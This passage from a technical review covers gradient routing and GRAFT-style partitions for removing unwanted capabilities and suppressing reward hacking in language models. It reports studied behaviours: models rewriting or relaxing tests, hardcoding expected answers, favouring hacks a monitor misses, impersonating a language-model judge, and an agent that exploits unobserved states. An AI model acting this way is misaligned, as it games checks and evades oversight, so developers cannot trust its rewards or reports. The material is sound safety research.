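Filtering also had trouble removing the trigger. When Schoepf and colleagues retrained a network without the known bad images, the few unidentified ones were enough to teach it the trigger again. Random errors that were missed did less harm, since each affected only its own image.

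The paper's own method, REM, works on a network that has already been trained. It adds untrained neurons, then cleans the original ones with an existing unlearning technique, using only the known bad images. Training then continues on the remaining data, including any undiscovered bad images, while masks steer the corruption into the new neurons. The developer then removes those neurons. REM was the only method that did well on all three kinds of corruption across the whole range of recall.

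This makes it attractive for developers who discover a problem late. But the networks and images were small, and the goal was to restore correct labels. Removing a body of knowledge from a language model after training is harder, and the unlearning results described earlier give little reason to expect the cleaning step to work as well there.

### Scale and independence

Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest has 5 billion. Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, but they trained neurons added to a frozen model, an easier setting than pretraining. Nearly all the evidence comes from measuring loss on text, not from testing for dangerous skills.

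The supporting evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Alex Cloud, the first author of the original gradient routing paper, also co-wrote the papers on selective gradient masking and GRAM. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler worked on the first two papers and Cem Anil on the last two. Shared authors are normal when a method is new, and they don't make the results wrong.

Ghosal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and a data company, are not part of that group, and their attempt at gradient masking in pretraining was the least successful. They seem to have left the removable neurons switched on for all text during training, whereas Shilov and colleagues also train with them switched off. The poor result may be due more to this difference than to hard partitions in general.

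## Absorption: whether unflagged examples follow the partition

A hard mask doesn't affect unflagged examples, so they update the kept parameters with a coefficient of 1. Yet when Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text unflagged, the ablated model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen less than 1% of that text. Absorption would explain this if most of what a network learns from unflagged examples ends up in the removable part.

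Cloud and colleagues argue for absorption in three steps. Training the removable part on flagged examples creates features in it, which are internal values that track something about the input, such as whether a text is about California. Those features then reduce the model's error on related examples that nobody flagged. Because less error is left to correct, the kept part doesn't learn the same features.

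### A head start in the toy model

In the earlier model ŷ = a·x + b·x, a is kept and b is removable. Suppose the unwanted lesson is to answer 1 for input 1, and flagged examples have already raised b to 0.25 while a is at 0.01. On the first unflagged example, the error is 0.74 instead of the 0.99 it would be without b, so a's update is about a quarter smaller. But a and b have the same gradient, so they rise by equal amounts. When the error reaches zero, a is at 0.38, which means the kept part has learned more than a third of the lesson.

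Deeper networks multiply parameters together along each path. With two parameters per branch, the model becomes ŷ = a₁·a₂·x + b₁·b₂·x. If the kept parameters start at 0.1 each and the removable ones at 0.5 each, the branches initially contribute 0.01 and 0.25, as before. But each parameter's gradient is now proportional to its partner, so the removable parameters take steps five times as large. When the error reaches zero, the kept branch contributes only about 0.04.

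Larger updates to the removable branch don't affect the kept branch's update on the same step, which depends on the error and the kept branch's own values. They protect the kept branch on later steps by reducing the error that would otherwise drive its updates. *Selective modularity* lists whether absorbing features reinforce themselves as an open question, and they do reinforce themselves in this small model.

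Adam would probably weaken the effect by evening out the step sizes. With equal steps, the kept branch would end at about 0.23. Kept parameters would move less than that if wanted examples also train them heavily.

Ward and colleagues found a similar contrast when choosing what to add to their frozen model. In their tests, LoRA, a common method that adds trainable parameters as a correction to an existing weight matrix, separated the behaviors less well than extra neurons did. Two corrections to the same matrix add up, as a and b do in the simpler model. If the corrections could take any form, both would get identical gradients from every unflagged attempt. Roland and colleagues found little difference between LoRA and extra neurons in GRAM, but all the restricted text in that comparison had labels, so the result did not depend on absorption.

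### Features that spread beyond the flags

Cloud and colleagues tested whether routing a single word would affect related words. They trained a 303-million-parameter transformer on educational web text. A transformer passes a list of numbers for each token from one layer to the next. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient to every number in that list except the first, in layers 6 to 18.

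A token's output vector determines the score the model gives it as a possible next token. After training, they checked which tokens' output vectors aligned most closely with the direction of that first number. "California" came first, followed by two variants of the word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona, Sacramento and "Los". Adding a single value to the first number was enough to steer the model toward writing about California.

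The experiment shows that a feature built from one word can work for others, but it is weaker evidence about where the network learned those other words. Language models generally give related words similar output vectors, so shifting the vector for "California" would tend to shift the one for "Oregon" too. The rest of the list may also still carry much of what the model has learned about Oregon.

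Ward and colleagues found that reward hacking can spread in a similar way. They trained a model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the test code, then gave it programming problems in a similar format. With the removable neurons on, it cheated on about 40% of the problems in one set, mostly by copying the visible test's expected answers into its code, which the puzzles had offered no way to do. With those neurons deleted, the rate was about 10%, close to the original model's 11.5%. The effect depended on a familiar format. In four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the cheating rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original model's, even with the removable neurons on.

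Sometimes the model doesn't learn enough from the flagged examples. One of Ward and colleagues' toy environments gives extra reward for the same four words as the earlier one, but the model does sums and the monitor catches only answers containing "indeed". GRAFT reduces hacking there to about zero. When Ward and colleagues reversed the monitor so that it missed "indeed", the trained model hacked about 60% of the time.

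The reversal may have done harm here because it left too few flagged examples at the start for the removable part to get far enough ahead of the kept part. Before training, about 81% of the hacks contained "indeed", so the reversed monitor would have caught only about 19% of them. The same reversal did little harm in two other environments, where the reversed monitors would have caught about 41% and 67% at the start.

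### The need for a shared forward pass

The removable part can reduce the error on an unflagged example only if it is active on that example. It isn't active in DEMix, which runs a separate subnetwork for each subject. Cloud and colleagues trained a version of DEMix on children's stories, with one set of subnetworks for flagged forest stories and another for everything else. They then deleted the forest subnetworks and ran forest stories through the others.

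Whenever some forest stories had been unflagged, deleting the forest subnetworks made the model better at forest stories. The remaining subnetworks had learned from the unflagged forest stories and from many more ordinary ones. So DEMix did not confine the unwanted learning to the forest subnetworks, as the absorption argument predicts. However, the forest subnetworks would have been weak anyway, because they also had to learn basic English from a small share of the data. Roland and colleagues found that DEMix did poorly for this reason even with complete labels.

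Roland and colleagues' own test of GRAM with missing labels is more informative. They trained models with 400 million parameters on general text and four restricted subjects, and hid half of the labels. On unlabeled text, GRAM ran and updated the whole network, including every module. The two comparison methods, filtering and add-ons to a frozen general model, treated unlabeled text as general text, so no removable part was active when the kept parameters learned from it.

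After ablation, GRAM's score on the restricted subjects matched that of an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute. Both other methods matched one trained with 85%. On general text, GRAM did slightly worse than filtering, at 96% compared with 99%.

GRAM removed more than filtering did, although the coefficients alone would lead us to expect the opposite. The filtered model's parameters learned from the unlabeled half of the restricted text. GRAM's kept parameters learned from at least three-quarters of it, because Roland and colleagues set the update probability to 0.5, which let those parameters learn from about half of the labeled batches as well as the unlabeled half.

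This is the best evidence for absorption so far, but it is indirect. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but leave open whether direct investigation would confirm this. They also had to make the modules much smaller than in their other experiments to get good results. Alternatively, the kept parameters may have learned the restricted subjects in a form that works only with the modules attached. Ablation would then disrupt that knowledge without removing it, and a relearning test could reveal it.

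### Gradient sizes

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They had trained a bilingual model with perfect flags, and they ran test stories through it without masks. For each story, they measured the gradient on the kept and removable parameters, relative to the size of those parameters. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable part than in the kept part, and the reverse was true for English stories. The removable part also had much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. They take this as confirmation that absorption happens in practice.

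Leakage, though, depends on the kept parameters, where Spanish and English produced gradients of similar size. Comparing the kept and removable parameters' gradients doesn't settle the question either, because a large gradient on the removable parameters does not shrink the kept parameters' update on the same step. Measuring the kept parameters' gradient on the same Spanish story with the removable part on and then off would be more informative.

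The test is also limited because it came after the removable part had finished learning from a complete set of flagged Spanish stories. Absorption has to work earlier, while the removable part is still learning and some flags are missing.

Ward and colleagues briefly mention looking for the same pattern in exploratory runs in their toy environments. The gradients did not separate strongly between the kept and removable neurons. One reason may be that the frozen model already has features for words such as "indeed", so the new neurons only have to make those words more likely, which either set could do about equally well.

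### Other explanations for GRAFT's results

GRAFT suppresses many hacks that its monitor misses, and Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations besides absorption. One is that the model rarely tries those hacks, because a model that already earns full reward from a detectable hack gains little by finding another. This happened in the arithmetic puzzles, where the model learned the detectable hack and the undetectable kinds never emerged, so that experiment provides little evidence about absorption.

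Reduced exploration can't account for all the results. Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts were hacks, and only a fifth of those were flagged. The model's behavior couldn't remove the unflagged hacks from the data, yet GRAFT still suppressed hacking. In some of the toy environments, the model also kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

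The other explanation is inoculation. If the flagged hacks have taught the removable part to hack in general, the full model already gives undetected hacks a high probability, so they cause only small updates to the kept part. This is the reduced error in Cloud and colleagues' argument. Ward and colleagues use "absorption" more narrowly, for a change in how each update is divided between the two parts, in which an undetected hack strengthens features in the removable part instead of creating new ones in the kept part.

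In the coding experiment, a separate test of inoculation trained a removable part on the flagged hacks alone, froze it, and then trained the kept part on the remaining data. GRAFT did better, which suggests that a fixed removable part is not enough. But GRAFT's removable part continues to learn from the unflagged hacks, so it may simply become better at inoculating. The comparison is also limited to one training run per method and 99 test tasks.

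### Whether soft gates could absorb

A learned gate can leave the removable branch partly on for unflagged examples. If a gate g multiplies that branch, giving ŷ = a·x + g·b·x, then g scales both the branch's contribution to the output and the gradient of b. At g = 0.9, absorption should work nearly as well as with no gate. At g = 0.05, the removable branch hardly reduces the error or learns from it, while the kept branch learns at almost the full rate.

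A nearly closed gate is also slow to open. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* notes that the gradient reaching a sigmoid gate, a common kind whose value g lies between 0 and 1, includes the factor g(1 − g). This factor falls from 0.25 when g is 0.5 to about 0.05 when g is 0.05.

*Selective modularity* describes the resulting tradeoff. Gates can make ablation less disruptive, because the network has already trained with the removable part nearly off. But if the gate closes on harmful text during training, the rest of the network learns that text. The removable part could therefore absorb unflagged examples only if the soft gate opened on them, which depends on how well the gate generalizes from flagged ones.

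Cloud and colleagues' grid experiment, where a learned gate mixes two subnetworks, gives some reason for optimism. They wanted the agent to walk to a diamond rather than a ghost. Training could label an episode only if the agent reached a target that was under observation. In labeled episodes, the gate also learned to open the subnetwork matching that target. In all other episodes, the whole network updated as usual.

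Afterward, they set the gate by hand to use only the diamond subnetwork. The agent beat the alternatives even when each target had only a 1% chance of being under observation. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much observation. Agents could see which targets were under observation, and one trained with an ordinary penalty for observed ghosts learned to seek out nearby unobserved ones. The observed episodes used hard stop-gradients, so the gated agent's success is not evidence for a purely soft separation. The task was also small, a five-by-five grid.

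### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Supervised training on fixed data would rule out differences in exploration. A researcher could take a network in which flagged examples have already built some features in the removable part, make three copies, and train them all on the same unflagged examples. The first copy would train normally. The second would keep the removable part on but frozen, so its only inoculation would be what the flagged examples had already provided. The third would train with the removable part off. The researcher would then ablate the removable part in all three copies and run relearning tests.

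The toy models give an idea of what to expect. The table shows the fraction of the unwanted lesson that the kept branch has learned once plain gradient descent has eliminated the error.

| Removable part during training on unflagged examples | One parameter per branch | Two parameters per branch |
|---|---|---|
| On and learning | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| On but frozen | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Off | 1 | 1 |

If a real network showed a similar gap between the learning and frozen copies, the removable part's continued learning would account for most of the protection. If those two copies leaked about equally, and less than the copy with the removable part off, inoculation from the flagged examples would be enough to explain the protection. Repeating the test from earlier and later points in training would show how large a head start the removable part needs.

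## Partition or penalty when the detector misses cases

Developers supply the examples in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning the examples are the model's own attempts, so a detector's classifications can change both what the model learns from past attempts and what it tries next.

One remedy for reward hacking is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a monitor flags a hack. Another, a hard partition, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the flags only to choose which parameters to update. Cloud and colleagues compared the two in a small grid, and Ward and colleagues compared them in language models.

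### How a blind spot enters the reward

Let r be the reward for an attempt, λ the size of the penalty, and M a number that is 1 if the monitor flags the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. Under a penalty, the model trains on

r − λ·M

A hack that the monitor misses has M = 0, so it earns the full r however large λ is.

In the environment described earlier, certain words earn extra reward and the monitor misses only "indeed". The table shows what a correct answer earns.

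| Correct answer | Flagged | Reward | Reward with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With "actually" | Yes | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| With "indeed" | No | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Without the penalty, "actually" and "indeed" pay equally well. With it, "indeed" pays best, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that.

An answer with "indeed" earns only 0.1 more reward than a plain answer, but the training algorithm magnifies the difference. Ward and colleagues divide each attempt's distance from the average reward by the spread of rewards at that prompt. Once the flagged words have disappeared, a group might contain two plain answers and two with "indeed". Their rewards lie 0.05 below and above the average, and the spread is also 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1, which push the model at full strength toward the word the monitor can't detect.

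Filtering has much the same problem here, even though it changes no rewards. If training drops flagged attempts from the update, the only hacks it reinforces are the ones the monitor misses. The model then learns to produce more of these hacks, so the amount of missed data grows during reinforcement learning, whereas it is fixed in pretraining.

With a partition, "actually" and "indeed" receive the same reward, so there is no incentive to prefer the undetected hack. But both receive more reward than a plain answer, and an unflagged "indeed" updates the kept neurons with a coefficient of 1, which reinforces the hack. The partition removes only the incentive that the monitor would have added. Whether the kept neurons still learn to hack depends on how often the model produces unflagged hacks and how much of the hacking behavior the removable neurons learn instead.

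A penalty works well if the monitor misses nothing. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested penalties that could use the true hacking status of each attempt. Hacking fell below 20%, larger penalties worked better than smaller ones, and performance on the real task improved throughout training.

When the monitor is fallible, the outcome is harder to predict. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites earlier work in which training against a monitor sometimes produced honest models and sometimes evasive ones. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor that is useful early in training may later stop detecting bad behavior. They cite cases in which models trained against a language-model judge learned hacks too subtle for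 the judge to catch, or tricked the judge by impersonating it.

### An agent that can see when it is observed

Cloud and colleagues' grid agent, introduced earlier, faces this problem in a simple form. It should walk to the diamond and not the ghost, and it can see which of them is under observation. When it reaches an unobserved target, the training code records that it reached a target but not which one.

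No reward based on those labels can express what the developers want, because unobserved diamonds and unobserved ghosts produce the same label and so must receive the same reward.

The penalty version gives −1 for an observed ghost and +1 for any other target. If rewards shrink by 3% per step, as they do in the paper's evaluation, an unobserved ghost two steps away is worth 0.94 and a diamond five steps away is worth 0.86. The agent therefore earns more by going to the ghost, and by the end of training it did so whenever the ghost was unobserved and closer than the diamond. When only 10% of ghosts are observed, the agent is rewarded for reaching the other 90%. Longer training made the agent better at earning this reward, which moved its behavior further from what the developers wanted.

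The partitioned agent earns the same reward for a ghost as for a diamond, and the label decides only which of its two subnetworks learns. (The formula in the paper pays only for observed targets. Since the method is supposed to learn from unobserved episodes too, this may be a slip.)

Training only on observed episodes failed whenever the observation level was below 40%, however long training lasted. Those episodes are not a random sample, because the agent's choice of target helps determine which episodes the code can label. Cloud and colleagues also tested an unrealistic filter that had access to every outcome and used a random share of the episodes. At 10% observation, the filtered agent needed three to four times as many steps as the partitioned agent to reach the same performance, but it eventually scored about 0.2 higher, on a scale where a diamond is worth 1 and a ghost −1. The partitioned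 agent almost never sought out a ghost, but it would walk into one on the shortest path to the diamond.

The stop-gradients alone did not keep the subnetworks separate. When Cloud and colleagues fixed the gate at one half, the subnetworks specialized a little early on, but on average the difference faded. With a learned gate and no stop-gradients, they didn't specialize reliably. The hard mask's effect probably faded because most episodes had no label and updated both subnetworks as usual.

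Cloud and colleagues also ask whether a developer should try to isolate capabilities or dispositions. For example, working out a route to the ghost is a capability, and choosing to follow it is a disposition. Capabilities are hard to separate because finding a ghost and finding a diamond take nearly the same skills. Dispositions should be easier to separate, but deleting one leaves the rest of the network running under conditions it was never trained in.

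### GRAFT's training loop

GRAFT addresses that second difficulty by training the kept part on its own some of the time. In Ward and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, the kept and removable sets each have 64 neurons per layer and together make the model about 0.7% larger. The new neurons have no effect at first because their output weights start at zero.

Each round of training then goes as follows:

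1. With both sets switched on, the model makes a batch of attempts at the target tasks, and the reward function scores them.
2. With only the kept set switched on, the model makes a smaller batch of attempts in an anchor environment, which contains similar tasks but ideally no way to hack.
3. The monitor flags the target attempts in which it recognizes a hack. Their rewards stay the same.
4. The code computes each attempt's advantage, leaving flagged attempts out of the average.
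5. The code updates the two sets of neurons with different gradients.

If G is the summed gradient from a group of attempts, taken with respect to the set being updated, and N is the total number of attempts, the gradients in step 5 are

g_kept = (1/N) · (G_unflagged + 0·G_flagged + G_anchor)

g_removable = (1/N) · (G_unflagged + 2·G_flagged)

The optimizer correction described earlier stops Adam from cancelling the 0 and the 2.

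Without step 2, the kept neurons would train only alongside the removable ones, so training would not directly improve how they perform alone. The anchor attempts can be a small share of the total. The 8-billion-parameter runs used 64 for every 1,024 target attempts.

### Arithmetic puzzles

Ward and colleagues' main test used the environment from *Countdown-Code* and Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The model gets a few whole numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. It returns its solution and the test that checks it, and earns full reward if the solution passes. It can therefore cheat by changing the test or the puzzle. The monitor catches every hack that makes the test pass automatically, but misses every hack that relaxes the rules or substitutes an easier puzzle.

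Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on example solutions so that it would explore hacks more consistently. After this fine-tuning, it hacked on 4.7% of attempts. This starting point affects later hacking. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from their fine-tuning examples, hacking stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed.

Without any intervention, the model learned to use the detectable hack on most attempts. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the average score on a version of the puzzles with no way to cheat fell far below the starting model's.

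With a penalty, the detectable hack disappeared, and the model instead relaxed the rules on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made no qualitative difference. A developer who saw only the reward and the flags might well have thought this model wasn't hacking. To illustrate this, Ward and colleagues rank the models other than GRAFT's by reward minus twice the flagged hack rate. The top-ranked model is a penalized one that hacks on 28% of attempts.

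GRAFT's full model used the detectable hack on up to 38% of attempts. After ablation, the total hack rate was 1.6%, lower than before training. Ward and colleagues report an improvement of roughly 16 percentage points on the version without hacks, but their results table lists scores of 79.2% and 60.2%, a difference of 19 points. Either improvement matches the best alternatives. When they trained both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model did as well on the task but hacked on about 22% of attempts. The extra neurons and anchor tasks therefore couldn't have produced the low hack rate alone; it came from the routing.

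The undetectable kinds never became established in these runs, so the result shows only that the partition did not push the model toward them.

### Inducing the behavior from outside

Two other methods in this test also try to keep hacking out of the parameters. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to hack during training and drops it afterward. If the instruction already makes the model hack, training puts less pressure on the model to hack by default. Preventative steering works similarly, but changes the model's internal values instead of its prompt. Ward and colleagues calculated the difference between the model's average internal values in attempts with hacks and in attempts without. They added this difference to the internal values throughout training and removed it for testing.

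Both are soft by the definition used here. Hacks still update all the trainable parameters, but the model is already likely to produce them, so the updates should be smaller. Ward and colleagues place GRAFT in the same family, with the removable neurons serving the same purpose as the prompt. GRAFT differs in that those neurons keep learning during training and the mask protects the kept set from updates on flagged hacks.

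On the puzzles, both methods reduced hacking without eliminating it, and their task scores were lower than GRAFT's. The comparison may be a little unfair to inoculation prompting. Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, the penalty and steering, but for inoculation prompting they reused the rate from training without intervention, which was three times GRAFT's.

Inoculation prompting was no longer at a disadvantage when only half the prompts allowed hacking. It matched GRAFT on both hacking and task performance, and every method reached about the same task score. The model could keep practicing the real task on the prompts without a loophole, even if it hacked on all the others. Inoculation prompting also needs no monitor during training, which makes it the simpler choice in such a case. In runs by Khalifa and colleagues, it suppressed hacking faster than penalties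 did, but real task performance dropped early and only partly recovered.

Ward and colleagues also gave the other puzzle-trained models the programming problems described earlier, from the practice site LeetCode. The rates below are totals across all the kinds of hack they report.

| Training | Hacking on LeetCode | Share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| No intervention | 62.9% | 19.5% |
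| Preventative steering | 42.6% | 19.0% |
| Reward penalty | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| GRAFT without routing | 24.5% | 29.0% |
| GRAFT after ablation | 9.9% | 31.3% |
| Anchor tasks only | 8.8% | 46.4% |

The penalized model hacked over three times as often as the starting model, on a kind of task where it had never been penalized. With only three runs the exact rate is uncertain, but the hacking clearly extended beyond the loophole in the puzzles. GRAFT's result in the last row warrants some caution because its anchor tasks were LeetCode problems, so it had trained on honest solutions to this kind of task and the penalized model hadn't. But the version without routing had the same training and still hacked on about a quarter of the problems.

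### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues then trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, in six toy environments. The tasks included repeating a phrase, adding numbers, sorting a list, and answering questions about objects or cities. The model could earn extra reward through hacks such as adding filler words, flattering or copying out the list unsorted. Hacking earned no extra reward on half the prompts, which the model could identify from a cue in the prompt. Before training, the models hacked in 0.3% to 14.7% of attempts.

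In these environments, as in the puzzles, penalties and filtering nearly eliminated detectable hacks but made undetectable ones common. Under GRAFT, the full model learned to hack without favoring either type. After ablation, it hacked less than models trained with any other method and did better on the intended tasks than the untrained model.

Ward and colleagues adjusted the hacks and monitors in these environments until ordinary training led to frequent detectable hacking and a penalty failed to suppress undetectable hacking. They did not adjust the split between detectable and undetectable hacks to suit GRAFT. The results show what can happen when a monitor has a blind spot the model can learn, but they don't measure how often real monitors have one.

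GRAFT also used a penalty in this test. Good anchor tasks were hard to find for such a weak model, so the anchor attempts, which made up a fifth of all attempts, came from the target environment itself, and each flagged one lost 2 points. The kept neurons therefore received some reward signal from the monitor, which makes this a mixture of hard and soft separation.

In a follow-up, Ward and colleagues used only the prompts without a loophole as anchors and dropped the penalty. GRAFT's hack rate after ablation was zero even with 16 target attempts for every anchor attempt. Reward penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the six environments, even when half the attempts came from the anchor prompts. The follow-up is stronger evidence that the partition itself prevents hacking, but weaker evidence about task performance, because the anchor prompts teach the real task and may account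 for all of the improvement.

They also made the monitor less reliable on the hacks it could recognize, so that it caught a random 50%, 25% or 10% of them. GRAFT hacked less than the penalized model at every level, and often much less than an unprotected model even at 10%. But the penalty was always 2 points. At 10% recall, the average penalty for a detectable hack was therefore only 0.2 points, while the largest bonus for hacking was at least 0.3 in every environment. A model could gain reward on average even from hacks the monitor was able to recognize. A penalty of 10 points would have made the comparison fairer.

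### When the partition fails

GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than a penalty does. One reason is that unflagged honest attempts train both sets of neurons, so ablation removes some of what the model learned about the task.

A partition also does nothing to make the model try the task honestly. In a harder version of the sorting environment, Ward and colleagues removed the obvious cue that distinguished prompts with no loophole. The model then copied out the list unsorted on every prompt. None of its attempts contained a sorted list, so the kept neurons had nothing to learn from and GRAFT couldn't recover. A penalty did slightly better, because the model no longer gained from the detectable form of copying and so had more reason to try sorting.

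The anchor attempts can be essential. In the toy environments, leaving them out brought task performance to near zero in two cases and below the untrained model's in another. On the arithmetic puzzles, they made no significant difference. Without them, the model scored 77.8% and hacked on 0.4% of attempts. Ward and colleagues suspect that they would matter there too if training ran longer than 200 steps.

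Anchors may also be hard to supply. If the anchor tasks contain a loophole that the monitor misses, the kept neurons can learn to exploit it, and reinforcement learning will strengthen that behavior in them because no removable neurons are available to learn it instead. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that developers can check for loopholes in advance.

GRAFT can also fail to prevent hacking. With the reversed monitor described earlier, the model hacked about 60% of the time. A developer might not notice, because the flags would not show it.

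The type of added parameters also matters, as LoRA gave a weaker separation than extra neurons did. The extra neurons add little overhead in practice, because after ablation the developer can merge the remaining ones into the original layers. The result is an ordinary model with slightly wider layers.

Training may also have to run longer, because in some of the toy environments the ablated model's hacking declined only after the full model's reward had leveled off. The full model keeps hacking until training ends, whereas a penalty at least discourages the hacks that the monitor detects. This hacking is harmless in arithmetic puzzles but could matter for an agent that trains with access to real systems.

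### Recorded attempts in a 32-billion-parameter model

The largest experiment, described earlier, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding attempts, without exploration. The recordings come from Terminal Wrench, a dataset of programming tasks with flawed grading, and each covers many rounds of commands. The anchor examples were a random 1% of the unflagged data, including hacks the detector missed. Including these hacks is less risky here because the model can't add more hacks to a fixed dataset.

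The alternatives included filtering with perfect knowledge of which attempts were hacks, and filtering with the actual flags, which leaves a dataset that is 44% hacks. They also included two inoculation prompts and an inoculation adapter, the frozen removable part described in the discussion of absorption. Another alternative, gradient ascent, multiplied the gradients of flagged examples by a negative number between −1 and −4, and Ward and colleagues report the setting that worked best.

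The models attempted 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling them to exploit flaws in the grading. With that prompt, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the tasks. The untrained model and the perfectly filtered one each hacked on about 30%, and GRAFT without routing hacked on about 80%. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as the perfectly filtered model. With only one attempt at each of the 99 tasks, a true hack rate of up to about 3% could still have produced no hacks.

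GRAFT beat perfect filtering, which is odd because a model that never trains on hacks should keep whatever tendency it started with, and the filtered model did. GRAFT's kept neurons must have learned to counteract that tendency. The overshoot seen in the toy model, where a rose to 4 to offset a b of −1, may explain this. While the removable neurons push toward hacking, the kept neurons have to offset that push to reproduce the honest attempts, and after ablation only the offset remains. If so, the zero reflects both the absence of unwanted learning and a side effect of training the two sets together. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an explicit instruction to hack may not be desirable, since a developer might give one to test a grading system.

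Without the prompt, every model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks except the one with no intervention and the one filtered with the actual flags. GRAFT had one of the lowest rates, but the version without routing also stayed under 5% and solved more tasks honestly. Gradient ascent was under 5% too, so this experiment can't show that a coefficient of zero is better than a negative one for ordinary use. Each method had a single training run, and the flagged hacks were a random sample of all hacks, which is an easier test than a monitor that consistently misses certain kinds of hack.

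### Combining the two

A developer can combine the two methods. Ward and colleagues suggest that with several monitors, some could set penalties and others could route gradients. One sensible division would be to penalize hacks that a monitor can identify almost perfectly, such as changes to a protected file, and keep the more easily fooled monitors out of the reward. The penalty would help keep the model producing honest attempts, which a partition can't do.

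Nobody has tested that division with the monitors that large developers are likely to use. All the reinforcement learning monitors in Ward and colleagues' experiments follow simple rules with a known blind spot. A language model monitor's mistakes would be less regular, which might make it harder for the model in training to learn where they occur. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* has three more realistic environments where the division could be tested, covering programming, medical conversations and writing biographies.

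## Learned gates and expert routing

In the partitions described so far, developers decide which parameters a flagged example may update. In conditional computation, the network chooses for itself, one input at a time, which of its parts to use. The usual form is the mixture-of-experts layer mentioned earlier, in which a router weights the experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, trained language models with up to 4,096 experts in one layer, only four of them active on any word. The largest of these models had 24% lower perplexity than models that used about the same computing per word. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.)

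Shazeer and colleagues wanted to make a model larger without increasing the computation needed to run it, and most later work on routing has the same aim. The papers mostly report model quality, speed and whether training diverged. Very few measure leakage, so most of the claims about it below come from the mathematics of the gates.

### The gradients behind a softmax gate

For an input x, the router computes a logit h_i for each expert, and a function called softmax turns the logits into gates that add up to 1:

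p_i = exp(h_i) / (exp(h_1) + exp(h_2) + … + exp(h_n))

The layer's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs:

y = p_1·E_1(x) + p_2·E_2(x) + … + p_n·E_n(x)

Write δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to y. By the chain rule, the gradient reaching expert i's output is

p_i · δ

An expert's gate is therefore its coefficient. The router's gradient takes one more step, because raising one logit raises that expert's gate and lowers all the others. Collecting the terms gives a gradient at h_i of

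p_i · δ · (E_i − y)

Training raises an expert's logit if moving the output toward that expert's answer would lower the loss.

Suppose an unwanted example has the correct answer 3. A removable expert outputs 2 with a gate of 0.9, and a kept expert outputs 1 with a gate of 0.1. The layer outputs 1.9, so δ is −2.2 under the squared loss. The removable expert receives a gradient of −1.98 and the kept expert −0.22. The logit gradients are −0.198 for the removable expert and +0.198 for the kept one, so the next step shifts more weight to the removable expert and improves the separation.

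But that happens only because the removable expert gave the better output. If the kept expert output 2 and the removable one output 1, the same formula would raise the kept expert's gate. The router is trained to reduce the loss, which doesn't depend on which expert the developer plans to delete.

A small gate also hides some of what the kept expert learns. While its gate is 0.1, only a tenth of any change in its output reaches the layer's output. Once the developer deletes the removable expert, the softmax runs over the kept expert alone, so its gate becomes 1 and the full change reaches the layer's output. Under Adam, a gate of 0.1, like any small coefficient, may hardly slow the learning of parameters that other data rarely use.

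### Selecting one expert

Most mixture-of-experts language models run only the few experts with the highest gates. *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the router applies the softmax to all the logits, then drops the experts it did not select. With top-1 selection, the example above gives an output of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a δ of −2.4.

The table compares the two cases. The last row uses an example in which the shared layers below supply an input of 1, which the removable expert multiplies by 2 and the kept expert by 1.

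| Gradient reaching | Both experts on | Top-1 selection |
|---|---|---|
| Removable expert's output | −1.98 | −2.16 |
| Kept expert's output | −0.22 | 0 |
| Removable expert's logit | −0.198 | −0.432 |
| Kept expert's logit | 0.198 | 0.432 |
| Shared layers below, through the experts | −4.18 | −4.32 |

Under top-1 selection, the kept expert receives no gradient from this example. The shared layers are not protected. They receive slightly more gradient than before, plus a further contribution through the router. The router also still learns from the example, including the part that scores the kept expert, but it no longer does so by comparing the experts' answers, because the kept expert's answer is left out of the calculation.

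Shazeer and colleagues select experts first, then apply the softmax to the selected experts' logits. If only one expert is selected, its gate is 1 whatever its logit, so the router gets no gradient from the task loss. This protects the router from unwanted examples but also stops it from learning to route, so their method needs at least two active experts.

### Training a discrete choice

A gate that is either 0 or 1 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the logit usually doesn't change the output. At the threshold, the output jumps. Backpropagation can't train such a gate directly, so developers replace its derivative, soften the choice, or do both.

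The straight-through estimator uses the hard gate in the forward pass and the derivative of a soft one in the backward pass. If s is a soft gate between 0 and 1, and H is s rounded to 0 or 1, the code computes

g = sg(H − s) + s

where sg is the stop-gradient. The value of g is exactly H, but its gradient is that of s. When the gate is closed, the expert gets a coefficient of exactly 0 while the gate can still learn to open.

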